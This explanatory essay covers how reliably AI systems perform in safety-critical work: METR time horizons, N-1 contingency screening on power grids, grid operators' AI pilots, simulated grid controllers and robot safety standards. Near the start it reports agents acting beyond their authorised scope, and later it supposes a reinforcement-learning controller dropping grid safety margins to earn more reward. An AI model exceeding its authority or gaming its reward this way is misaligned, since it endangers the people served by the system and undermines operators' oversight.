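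Even a perfect safety score would prove little by the standards of functional safety. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 trials. By the rule of three, 130 trials without a breach would show a breach rate below about 2.3 percent, but only if the trials were independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. The study also used one software setup per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge breaches, and included no tasks involving physical equipment. In 2026, developers disclosed cases in which their agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

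### Sixteen hours at 50 percent, three at 80

Reports of AI progress often cite the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. To calculate it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each takes an expert. It then fits a curve that relates task length to the agent's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

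For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, the time horizon at 50 percent success was at least 16 hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that its tasks cannot measure longer horizons reliably, so the true figure could be higher. At 80 percent success, the horizon was a little over three hours, according to a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of at least about five.

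If the same curve continued, the horizon would be about four minutes at 99 percent success and less than a second at 99.99 percent. These figures illustrate how steeply the curve falls, but they are poor estimates. METR publishes no 99 percent figure because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve's shape may also be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

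Neither horizon is a dangerous-failure rate. METR counts every unsuccessful task as a failure, whether the agent gave up harmlessly or deleted something important. It counts failures per task, whereas a safety integrity level limits dangerous failures per demand or per hour. The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that software can check, and METR didn't choose them to match how often situations arise in any particular workplace. The horizon also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

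In November, METR published an update to its tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did less well on work that required judgment. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that the models designed for them useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

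The same month, the writer Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work than benchmarks suggest. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. These figures cover research, so they offer little direct evidence about machinery, but they support METR's caution that agents do worse on messier tasks.

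### Do larger models remove the problem?

Larger models and training sets have reduced average error. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 26 percent to under 3 percent with the move to deep learning, the many-layered form of machine learning used in today's models. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size. Models that reason through intermediate steps before answering were also more reliable overall than others. METR expects the length of tasks that models can complete at higher success rates to follow a similar upward trend to that at 50 and 80 percent.

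Smaller models, however, often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and so varies more between runs. One agent with 25.7 percent accuracy on GAIA had a higher overall reliability score than GPT-5.5, at 0.82 against 0.79. The score makes the weaker agent look better than it is, because it counts repeated failure as consistency and consistent failure is rarely useful, but the comparison does show that higher reliability does not always come with higher accuracy.

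Rabanser and colleagues defend separate measures of reliability against critics who argue that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They accept this argument for a model that never makes a mistake, but point out that current agents are far from that. The highest accuracy in the paper's GAIA results was 79.2 percent.

By the limit *E*/*q*, the average alone can guarantee an error rate below 1 percent in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 inputs only if the overall error rate is below one in a million. A larger model might perform well in that situation long before its overall error rate fell that low, but engineers would have to test the situation itself to find out.

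## What does a power grid require, and how has AI done there?

A power grid can run normally for years even when one broken line would cause a blackout. Engineers therefore judge it by whether it could withstand the failure of any one major component, rather than by its average performance. They check this every few minutes and keep the grid in a state where it could. An AI that helps run the grid has to meet the same standard.

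### Balance, line ratings, voltage and stability

Grids store very little energy between the power station and the customer, so supply has to equal demand at every moment. When a power station shuts down unexpectedly, the spinning machinery in the other stations makes up the difference for a few seconds by giving up some of its energy of motion. The machines slow down, and the frequency of the grid's alternating current falls with them. After a loss of Δ*P* megawatts (MW), the frequency starts to fall at the rate

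d*f*/d*t* = −*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency and *S* is the total rating of the running generators. *H*, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which their energy of motion could supply that full rating. Suppose a 60 Hz grid has 50,000 MW of generators running, with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, and loses 1,000 MW. The frequency starts to fall by 0.12 Hz a second. At that rate it would reach 59.5 Hz in about four seconds, barely enough time for a person to read the alarm. North American grids begin to cut off customers automatically at roughly that frequency, though the speed controls on other generators normally respond first. Data centres add to the difficulty. In 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, issued an alert about large computing loads whose demand drops or oscillates within seconds.

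Each line also has a rating, which is the most it can carry without damage or sagging too close to trees or the ground. Lines sag because current heats them and makes them stretch. Operators cannot directly set how much power a line carries, because power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. A change at one power station can therefore alter the flow on lines hundreds of miles away.

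Voltage must stay close to normal, typically within 5 or 10 percent. Low voltage can make motors draw more current, which pulls the voltage down further. High voltage can damage equipment, so protective devices disconnect the equipment.

The generators must also stay in step with one another. The power that flows between two parts of a grid is approximately

*P* = (*V*₁ × *V*₂ / *X*) × sin *δ*

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the voltages at the two ends, *X* is the reactance of the link (its opposition to alternating current), and *δ* is the angle by which one end's voltage wave leads the other's. The flow peaks at *V*₁*V*₂/*X*, when *δ* is 90 degrees. If the generators at one end are driven to send more than this, they speed up and fall out of step with the rest. When one of two identical parallel lines fails, *X* doubles and the maximum flow halves.

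Each task on a grid has its own deadline, and the deadlines largely determine what kind of control can do it.

| Time available | Task | What normally does it |
|---|---|---|
| About a tenth of a second | Isolate a short circuit | Protective relays and circuit breakers |
| Seconds | Stop a fall in frequency | Speed controls on generators, batteries |
| Seconds to minutes | Return the frequency to normal | Central automatic control |
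| About five minutes | Set each generator's output | Dispatch software that operators supervise |
| Minutes to half an hour | Relieve an overloaded line | Operators, with software advice |
| Hours to days | Decide which power stations to run | Planners and scheduling software |

A language-model agent that takes a minute to answer is far too slow for the first two tasks. It could help with the last two, where people would also have time to check its work.

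### Why two 100 MW lines may carry only 100 MW

A contingency is the loss of one grid component, such as a line or a generator. The N-1 rule requires a grid to stay within its limits after any single contingency.

Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, run in parallel from a power station to a city. If they carry 200 MW together, each is at its rating and every meter reads normal. But if lightning knocks out one line, the other has to carry all 200 MW, twice its rating. It overheats and disconnects, and the city loses its supply. If the lines carry only 100 MW together, either one can take the full load when the other fails. The N-1 rule therefore limits the pair to 100 MW.

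With more lines, the rule leaves a smaller share of capacity unused. Three such lines may carry 200 MW, and ten may carry 900 MW. Many operators also allow a line to exceed its normal rating briefly, because lines take time to heat up. If one line of a pair could carry 120 MW for 15 minutes after the other failed, the pair could carry 120 MW, provided that operators or an automatic system reduced the flow to 100 MW within those 15 minutes.

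The spare capacity costs money every day but is useful only on the rare day when something fails, so a trained controller could easily give it up. A controller trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for delivering cheap power over the two lines could earn more reward by running the pair at 160 MW. If each line fails once a year on average, about 96 percent of week-long tests would include no failure, and the controller would look better than a cautious operator in all of those tests. Designers have to build the N-1 rule into the reward, or check it separately with a safety filter that replaces any action that would break the rule.

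### Three missed cases a day

To check the rule on a real grid, engineers simulate each contingency with a full power-flow calculation, which finds the voltage and flow throughout the network. A large grid has thousands of contingencies, so operators often use a faster approximation to decide which ones need the full calculation. The usual approximation assumes that a fixed share *d* of the lost line's flow moves to each remaining line:

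new flow on line A = old flow on line A + *d* × old flow on lost line B

For the two parallel lines, *d* is 1. In a network with many paths, it is usually smaller. If line A carries 70 MW, line B carries 80 MW and *d* is 0.25, the loss of B leaves 70 + 0.25 × 80 = 90 MW on A. Software can do this calculation for thousands of contingencies almost at once and skip further checks on those that look safe. A trained model could do the same. In either case, the danger is that an unsafe contingency gets skipped, because nobody looks at it again.

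Suppose a screening model examines 5,000 contingencies every five minutes, and 10 of them are dangerous each time. It runs 288 times a day, so it screens 2,880 dangerous cases. If it misses 0.1 percent of them, about three go unflagged every day. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a model that flagged nothing would still be right about 4,990 of the 5,000 contingencies, or 99.8 percent.

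A missed case causes harm only if the component then fails before the next run. If each component fails once a year on average, the chance that it fails in a given five-minute interval is about 1 in 105,000. The model misses about 1,050 cases a year, so an unexpected overload would occur roughly once a century. That is once in about 880,000 hours, which falls within the band for SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level. The estimate assumes that misses and component failures are unrelated, but storms and heatwaves make lines fail more often and also put the grid in conditions for which the model has few examples. If components failed 100 times as often during the hours when the model missed cases, an unexpected overload would occur about once a year.

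Reducing the misses to one a year would require a miss rate of about one in a million. By the rule of three, engineers could show this with 3 million dangerous cases and no misses. A computer can generate the cases and the full calculation supplies the right answers, so this is more practical than it sounds. If 1 contingency in 500 is dangerous, engineers would have to simulate 1.5 billion contingencies to get 3 million dangerous ones. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports about 12 milliseconds per calculation on a network of 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. At that speed the whole test would take one processor about 200 days, and many processors could share it. Larger networks would need more time. It is harder to make the simulated cases resemble those that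 will occur on the real grid.

### How large grids have failed

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without the control-room staff noticing. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. After each loss, the staff should have adjusted the grid so that it could withstand another, but they did not know how weak it had become. The failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut off power to about 50 million people. The alarm software did not use AI, but an AI that summarised alarms for operators would create the same danger if it stopped working, or left out an important alarm, without anyone noticing.

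In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, by contrast, the voltage rose too high and generators disconnected to protect themselves. Some of those generators had been holding the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. Most of the peninsula lost power within seconds. Even a perfectly accurate screening model would have given no warning if it checked only line ratings, because overloaded lines did not cause the blackout.

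### What operators use AI for now

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT, which serves more than 27 million customers in Texas, uses machine learning to predict how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. Its tools update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the predictions of seven fairly simple models and add a separate deep-learning forecast for some extreme weather.

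Forecasting models can become outdated. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia. Its weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4 percent between March and May 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, give this as an example of how training data can stop representing current conditions. They add that the resulting loss of accuracy can be gradual, which makes it hard for staff to decide when to retrain a model or switch to a backup.

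AI has also begun to handle paperwork that affects the physical grid. Before a power station or line goes out of service for maintenance, its owner sends the grid operator a request, and engineers check whether the rest of the grid can manage without it. California's grid operator, CAISO, receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that language-model agents now review more than 500 of the next day's requests every night in under eight minutes. They compare each request with past ones, check its effects on the grid model and the market, and flag anything unusual before human reviewers start work.

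Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells the system, and his account of a 2026 conference panel gives no figure for how many faulty requests the agents miss. When someone in the audience asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing AI results with those of established methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. CAISO had taken a similar position during the pilot. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compared the work to airport security, where staff must verify every entry because one error can have serious consequences. They said that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory.

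The power industry's use of AI ranges from minimal to full integration, according to NERC's 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, as cited by ERCOT. The engineering association CIGRE surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them grid operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* then examined five uses, chosen partly for their maturity: forecasting renewable energy, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) draws on 110 experts and lists the leader of the CIGRE group as an author, so it probably describes the same survey. The roadmap concludes that grid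 operators need to change how they do research and development to adopt AI faster while maintaining high standards of testing and safety. This survey work predates most of the progress in language-model agents.

### What operators keep for people

In one project, the grid operator PJM used machine learning to read maintenance tickets and identify those that involved switching on new equipment. The manual process was slow and prone to error, so there was a good case for automating it. But few tickets involved new equipment, so the models had few examples to learn from, and tickets from different companies needed different preparation. PJM decided that the check was critical and should continue to rely on human judgment.

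PJM was similarly cautious about load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to prevent a wider failure. During a violent windstorm in 2022, it had to order load shedding in a network with 16 transmission components out of service and 10 contingencies to guard against. Its existing tools handled one contingency and one overloaded component at a time. Researchers developed a method that calculates how much load to cut to solve all the problems together and uses machine learning to group distribution lines into alternative plans. The tests succeeded, but staff concluded in an internal discussion that an operator would have to verify any plan before PJM issued it.

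Other projects ended for organisational reasons. A model that predicted power exchanges with neighbouring grids performed very well on some connections, but PJM ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. Another project detected unusual patterns of demand as a storm crossed the region, but operators couldn't use the patterns to decide what to do. These failures show that an accurate model can be useless, or become unsafe, if nobody is assigned to maintain it, but they provide little evidence about whether AI is safe.

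ERCOT has not yet adopted AI for the tasks closest to control. Its 2025 review lists faster calculation of generator settings under the N-1 rule only as a potential use. The conventional calculation takes so long that ERCOT can study only a limited number of situations in real time, and a faster model might let it study more. That would improve safety if the model's errors were rare and known. ERCOT also sees potential in language models that advise operators during emergencies, but it warns that these models are not adapted to physical principles and give variable answers, which limits their reliability in critical work.

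AI control of electricity use could bring larger benefits with less risk. A RAND article describes a model of one very cold week in Europe, in which AI adjusted the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings. The grid's energy reserves more than doubled and average costs fell by around 10 percent. AI that moved consumption to cheaper hours improved reserves but had little effect on prices, and AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. These results came from a simulation, although similar systems have started to enter service. A building controller that makes a mistake usually leaves some rooms too warm or too cold, which is much less serious than disconnecting a transmission line, but the risk would be greater if thousands of controllers made the same mistake at once.

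### Has AI caused a blackout?

No investigator appears to have publicly traced a blackout to a decision by an AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because AI has had little direct control over large grids. If operators check every recommendation, a clean record is partly due to the operators, and it doesn't show how often they had to correct the AI.

Even if AI controlled real grids without causing a blackout, this would at first be only weak evidence of its safety. Suppose AI had run ten large grids for five years each with no major failure. By the rule of three, those 50 grid-years would show only that such failures happen less often than about once every 17 years per grid. Many large grids already do better than that. To learn more from experience, operators would need to count smaller and more frequent events, such as recommendations that would have broken the N-1 rule if staff had followed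 them.

Conventional tools also make mistakes. ERCOT's rule-based system for finding errors in market prices has left some problems undetected for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning tool to replace it, and early results suggest that the new tool finds the causes of errors faster. An AI that makes some mistakes may still be better than the existing system, but only a direct comparison on the same cases could show that.

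### Trained controllers in simulated grids

Since operators don't let experimental controllers run real grids, researchers test them in simulators. The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French grid operator RTE began in 2019. A controller runs a simulated network in five-minute steps. It can reconnect lines within a substation to redirect power, switch lines in or out, and change generators' output. If it leaves a line overloaded for too long, the line disconnects. The run ends early if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

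In the 2020 contest, one track tested controllers with an opponent that disconnected lines without warning, and another varied the share of renewable energy. The contest drew over 300 participants. In *Learning to Run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) reviewed the results and judged that the best controller gave one demonstration of better-than-human performance. This is notable because substations can be rearranged in far too many ways for operators to examine by hand. But a controller can finish a run successfully and still have broken the N-1 rule for most of it, because the rule covers every disconnection that could have occurred and a run tests only those that did.

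Later benchmarks were designed to be stricter. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to design *RL2Grid*, a common set of tasks for reinforcement-learning methods, with safety constraints based on operators' expertise. They found that standard methods were not yet good enough for real systems. Ghamizi, Bojchevski and colleagues (2024), in *SafePowerGraph*, tested graph neural networks, which represent the grid as connected points and can approximate power-flow calculations. Their tests included line outages and changes in energy prices, which earlier benchmarks had neglected.

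### When the screening method stops working

Manoharan tested contingency screening as the grid moves into unfamiliar conditions. He used three public test networks, the largest with 1,354 buses. He set the line ratings so that each network met the N-1 rule at normal demand, then increased demand while generation only partly followed. The networks became heavily congested, and many contingencies would overload a line.

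On the largest network, the standard approximation classified 99 percent of contingencies as safe to skip. A full calculation showed that 33.5 percent of those skipped would overload a line. About 34 percent of all contingencies were dangerous, so the method did no better than skipping them at random. By these figures, it missed about 97 percent of the dangerous ones. Adding a 10 percent safety margin made no difference, because most of the dangerous contingencies had scores that predicted no overload at all. A threshold that Manoharan set using data from earlier conditions did even worse, as 67.1 percent of the contingencies it skipped were dangerous.

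The method that failed was the conventional approximation rather than a trained model, and it separated safe from dangerous contingencies well on the 300-bus network. The conditions were also extreme, since no operator would knowingly run a grid in which a third of contingencies cause overloads. The result still matters for AI because a trained screen also relies on a relationship that held in past data. Manoharan suggests that a learned model might handle the stressed conditions better, but he did not test one.

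He proposes a check that works even if the screen is useless. In each control period, software follows these steps:

1. It gives every contingency a danger score with the fast method.
2. It picks a random sample, ignoring the scores, and runs the full calculation on each contingency in it.
3. It uses the sample to find the highest score below which the share of dangerous contingencies is under a chosen limit, with a chosen level of confidence.
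4. It runs the full calculation on everything above that score and skips the rest.

The sample size follows from the same arithmetic as the rule of three. With a 10 percent chance of error, a limit of 15 percent requires a sample of 15 contingencies, all of them safe, from the group that the software would skip. A limit of 5 percent requires 45. A limit of 1 percent requires about 230, but the smallest test network has only 173 contingencies, so the software would have to check all of them. Manoharan's version needs somewhat larger samples because it also uses the results to choose the sample size.

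On the congested 1,354-bus network, the random checks reduced the dangerous share of the skipped contingencies from 33.5 to 1.1 percent, but they required a full calculation for 47 percent of contingencies instead of 1 percent. About 10 of the roughly 930 contingencies skipped in a single run were still dangerous. If a grid remained in that condition all day, with a run every five minutes, about 2,900 dangerous cases would go unflagged, compared with three in the earlier example. The method guarantees only that the dangerous share stays below the limit, which was 15 percent in this test. Manoharan therefore says that it cannot replace full checks where the rules require operators to verify every credible contingency.

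A second experiment tested a change caused by the controller itself. Manoharan replaced a simple rule for sharing output among generators with an economic controller that minimised cost and ignored the N-1 rule. On the 300-bus network, the share of dangerous contingencies rose from 30 to 61 percent with the same demand. A threshold set under the old rule now let through 16.6 percent, just above the limit of 15. The random checks reduced this to 4.3 percent but required full calculations on 84 percent of contingencies. The economic controller was conventional software, but a trained controller could cause the same kind of distribution shift, since it too may operate the grid in ways that the previous data don't cover. Manoharan left that test for future work.

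### Language-model agents as grid engineers

Besides making predictions, an engineer working on contingencies has to find the right data, choose a simulator, run it correctly, propose a remedy and show that it works. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether language-model agents can do this.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a description of a grid, a set of software tools, limits on what it may change and a fixed number of simulations. The agent has to find dangerous contingencies, propose permitted remedies and submit a report with its evidence. A separate program, hidden from the agent, recalculates the physics and scores the report, so the agent earns no credit for a remedy that sounds right but would leave a line overloaded.

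Mylonas and colleagues found that agents differed in how well they found the worst contingencies and in how they carried out the work. Some reran simulations, and an agent that uses up its simulations this way may have none left to check its own remedy. Some passed data to tools in the wrong format. Agents also differed in whether they backed their reports with evidence and explicitly submitted them. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) also evaluates agents with tests that a computer can run.

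*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones and the evidence comes in different forms. The best model achieved 74.2 percent joint accuracy. Performance varied across five stages: finding evidence, retrieving its contents, using tools, reasoning about the evidence and submitting the answer. An agent can be fairly reliable at each stage and still fail many tasks. If each of the five stages succeeded independently 94.2 percent of the time, all five would succeed in 74.2 percent of tasks.

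An agent with a 74 percent success rate could still save an engineer a good deal of time if its answers are much quicker to check than to produce. Grid studies suit this approach fairly well because a conventional simulator can check whether a proposed remedy keeps every line within its rating. The simulator helps less when the agent has overlooked a contingency, because it checks only the cases it is given. It may be safest to have conventional software list the contingencies and the agent suggest remedies.

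### When many operators use AI

All of these tests involve one AI at a time. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) models what might happen as more companies on the same grid adopt AI. This RAND working paper, which has not had formal peer review, uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do.

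The players are companies that generate electricity and companies that buy it for groups of customers. At each step, the program picks one company at random to change how much it generates or consumes. Every company's payoff includes a large penalty for any mismatch between total supply and demand. A company chooses action *a* with probability

Pr(*a*) = exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* × *u*(*a*′))

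where *u*(*a*) is its payoff from that action, the sum covers all the actions it can consider, and *T* sets how strongly it favours the best ones. Companies usually choose well but occasionally make a poor choice. In the main experiment, a company with AI can consider every possible action, and a company without it considers only actions close to its current one.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption, from 1 to 12 AI users of each type. With few AI users, the combined payoff of all the companies rose slowly and then stayed high. As the number of AI users increased, the payoff rose faster, but more simulations later dropped towards a much worse state. Large mistakes caused these drops. A company limited to small changes can make only small errors, which the next company can correct. A company with AI occasionally makes a very large change, and if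 it is a mistake, other companies may be unable to compensate, or may make further mistakes before anyone does.

The result depends heavily on how the model represents AI, which is as a wider choice of actions with the same tendency to make poor choices. Tapia and colleagues also modelled AI that acts faster, loses its network connection less often or picks the best action more reliably, and none of these caused a similar decline. But they changed one ability at a time, so the main experiment did not show what happens when companies gain both a wider choice and better judgment. They also could not fully reproduce the original model's results. In their version, some simulations fell into the worse state even before they introduced any differences between companies.

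The model is also much simpler than a physical grid. It includes the balance of supply and demand and transmission losses, but not the rating of each line or the voltage at each point. RAND's article describes it as "a working power grid" and says companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves. In the working paper, however, those companies had trouble compensating because their own choices were limited, not because they misunderstood anything.

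The experiment suggests limiting how far an AI can change a generator's output or a customer group's demand in one step. When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI users to actions close to their current ones, the simulations settled into a stable state, but the combined payoff was lower than the best results with a few unrestricted AI users. They thought a somewhat wider limit might raise the payoff, but did not test how wide it could be before the large drops returned.

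## What must a robot near people guarantee?

Tapia and colleagues steadied their simulated grid by limiting how far an AI could move in one step. Factories protect people from robots with similar limits. Most factory robots repeat a programmed movement whether or not someone is in the way, so engineers limit where the robots can go, how fast they move and how hard they can press.

### Fences, speed limits and contact limits

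The oldest protection is a fence with a switch on the gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Technicians still have to go inside to program and repair the robot, usually with it in a manual mode that limits it to a low speed, traditionally 250 mm per second.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application and the area around it, because an arm holding a knife is far more dangerous than the same arm holding a sponge. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists other changes, including cybersecurity requirements, two classes of robot for functional safety, and a test of the maximum force a Class I robot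 can exert. Operators must also be able to lock the mode selector, so that nobody can switch the robot to automatic while a colleague is inside the fence.

The revision also absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, by the US automation trade association A3, describes its four techniques. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area. In hand guiding, the person steers the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to keep a minimum distance between robot and person. Power and force limiting is the only technique that lets a moving robot touch a person, and it limits how hard the contact can be.

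Data on pain thresholds provide the basis for the contact limits, as Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* explains, and the limits differ between parts of the body. Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring:

*F* = *v* × √(*μ* × *k*)

Here *F* is the peak force, *v* the speed of contact, *k* the stiffness of the body part and *μ* the effective mass of the robot and body part combined. With a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 0.6 kg, contact at 1 metre per second produces about 210 newtons, and contact at 0.25 metres per second produces about 53 newtons. The specification limits pressure as well as force because a gentle push with a sharp edge can still cut.

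### How far away must a person be?

If the robot moves too fast for safe contact, it has to slow down or stop before it reaches anyone. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the minimum separation distance as a sum:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

Suppose an arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second. The sensors and controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate, stopping in 0.3 seconds. If the system does not measure the worker's speed, the specification sets an assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the gap is under half a metre.

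| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel, *S*ₕ | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, *S*ᵣ | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking, *S*ₛ | 0.5 m/s (average) × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Reach into the area before detection, *C* | assumed | 0.20 m |
| Error in the worker's position, *Z*_d | assumed | 0.05 m |
| Error in the robot's position, *Z*ᵣ | about 0.1 mm | 0.00 m |
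| Total | | 1.14 m |

The figure for the robot's position error comes from *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, which treats the error as negligible. The worker's movement accounts for more than half of the total distance. A robot that moved at 0.25 metres per second and stopped in 0.1 seconds would need a distance of only about 0.61 metres.

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required distance between the robot and the worker, so a vision model that took 0.4 seconds to react instead of 0.1 would raise that distance from 1.14 to 1.92 metres. The calculation has to use the longest possible delay, because an average would sometimes leave the gap too short. The calculation also assumes that the sensor detects the worker.

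Laser scanners, the usual sensors for detecting people near a robot, can't tell a person from a trolley, so the robot slows down for both. This wastes time, but safety doesn't depend on recognising anybody. Bricher and Müller tried to reduce the delay with deep learning. Their system located people, and in some versions individual body parts, with a colour and depth camera, then slowed the robot to a speed at which contact would stay within the limits. In a screwdriving task with a KUKA arm, it shortened the work cycle by up to 15 percent compared with conventional safety equipment.

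The saving creates a new risk, because the robot may not slow down if the model overlooks someone. Ladkin and Littlewood's figures require 300,000 failure-free hours even for SIL 1, but Bricher and Müller measured each model's delay for only 300 seconds. They call the result a feasibility study and "not a certified or deployable safety system".

Some engineers reject AI in safety functions altogether. *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a paper from Omron, which makes robots and safety equipment, recommends using AI to improve production but not for safety functions, and gives two reasons. Conventional systems often detect faults by running two channels on the same input and comparing the outputs, but two AI channels may disagree when neither is broken. Functional safety also assumes a constant failure rate during service, while an AI's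 error rate changes with its inputs. The first objection is weaker because many trained models always give the same output for the same input, so a designer can run identical copies. Comparing those copies would reveal a hardware fault but not a gap in the training data, and the second objection still applies to any model that encounters distribution shift.

### Robots that take instructions

A vision-language-action model is a trained controller that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into robot movements. Speech-recognition software can convert a spoken request into text for the model. Many of these models also take the robot's joint positions as input.

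Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to connect pictures and words, then train it on recorded demonstrations of robot tasks. Some of these models generate movements piece by piece, much as a language model generates words. Others start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth motion. Many plan a short run of movements at once, which saves computing time but means the robot acts on an old picture. At 20 movements a second, a run of ten takes half a second, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 cm.

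One such model can do many jobs without a programmer writing each movement. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks with household objects, many models succeed more than 90 percent of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test uses the same tasks as the training data, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see.

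### What happens when the scene changes

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks one at a time and tested ten models, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. The benchmark contains 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), which uses it. Developers of newer models have since reported their own results on it, including results for w²VLA, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

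| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | w²VLA | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.1 | 88.6 | 98.2 |
| Camera view | 15.8 | 59.7 | 9.8 | 60.9 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 58.4 |
| Wording | 61.0 | 81.5 | 88.6 | 91.2 |

Progress has been uneven. When the arm started from a different pose, π0 completed 6.6 percent of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT 37.2 percent and ΔWAM 96.2 percent. But ΔWAM did worse than both older models when the layout changed. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to the camera's view instead of in fixed room coordinates, and its model completed 82.1 percent of tasks when the layout changed and 69.7 percent when the camera changed.

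Camera position matters so much partly because some models receive images from only one viewpoint. OpenVLA-OFT normally has a second camera on the robot's wrist. A version without it fell to 16.8 percent when the main camera moved. A factory can bolt its cameras down and control the lighting, which makes these conditions part of the operating domain, but a household robot's makers have much less control over where it will work.

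The layout scores are misleadingly high because they combine two kinds of change. Several models coped well when Fei and colleagues added unrelated objects, but performance dropped sharply when they moved the target. Zhou and colleagues tested larger displacements and found that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 kept working up to about 0.4 units. The arms reached for where the object had been in training. In one test, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot.

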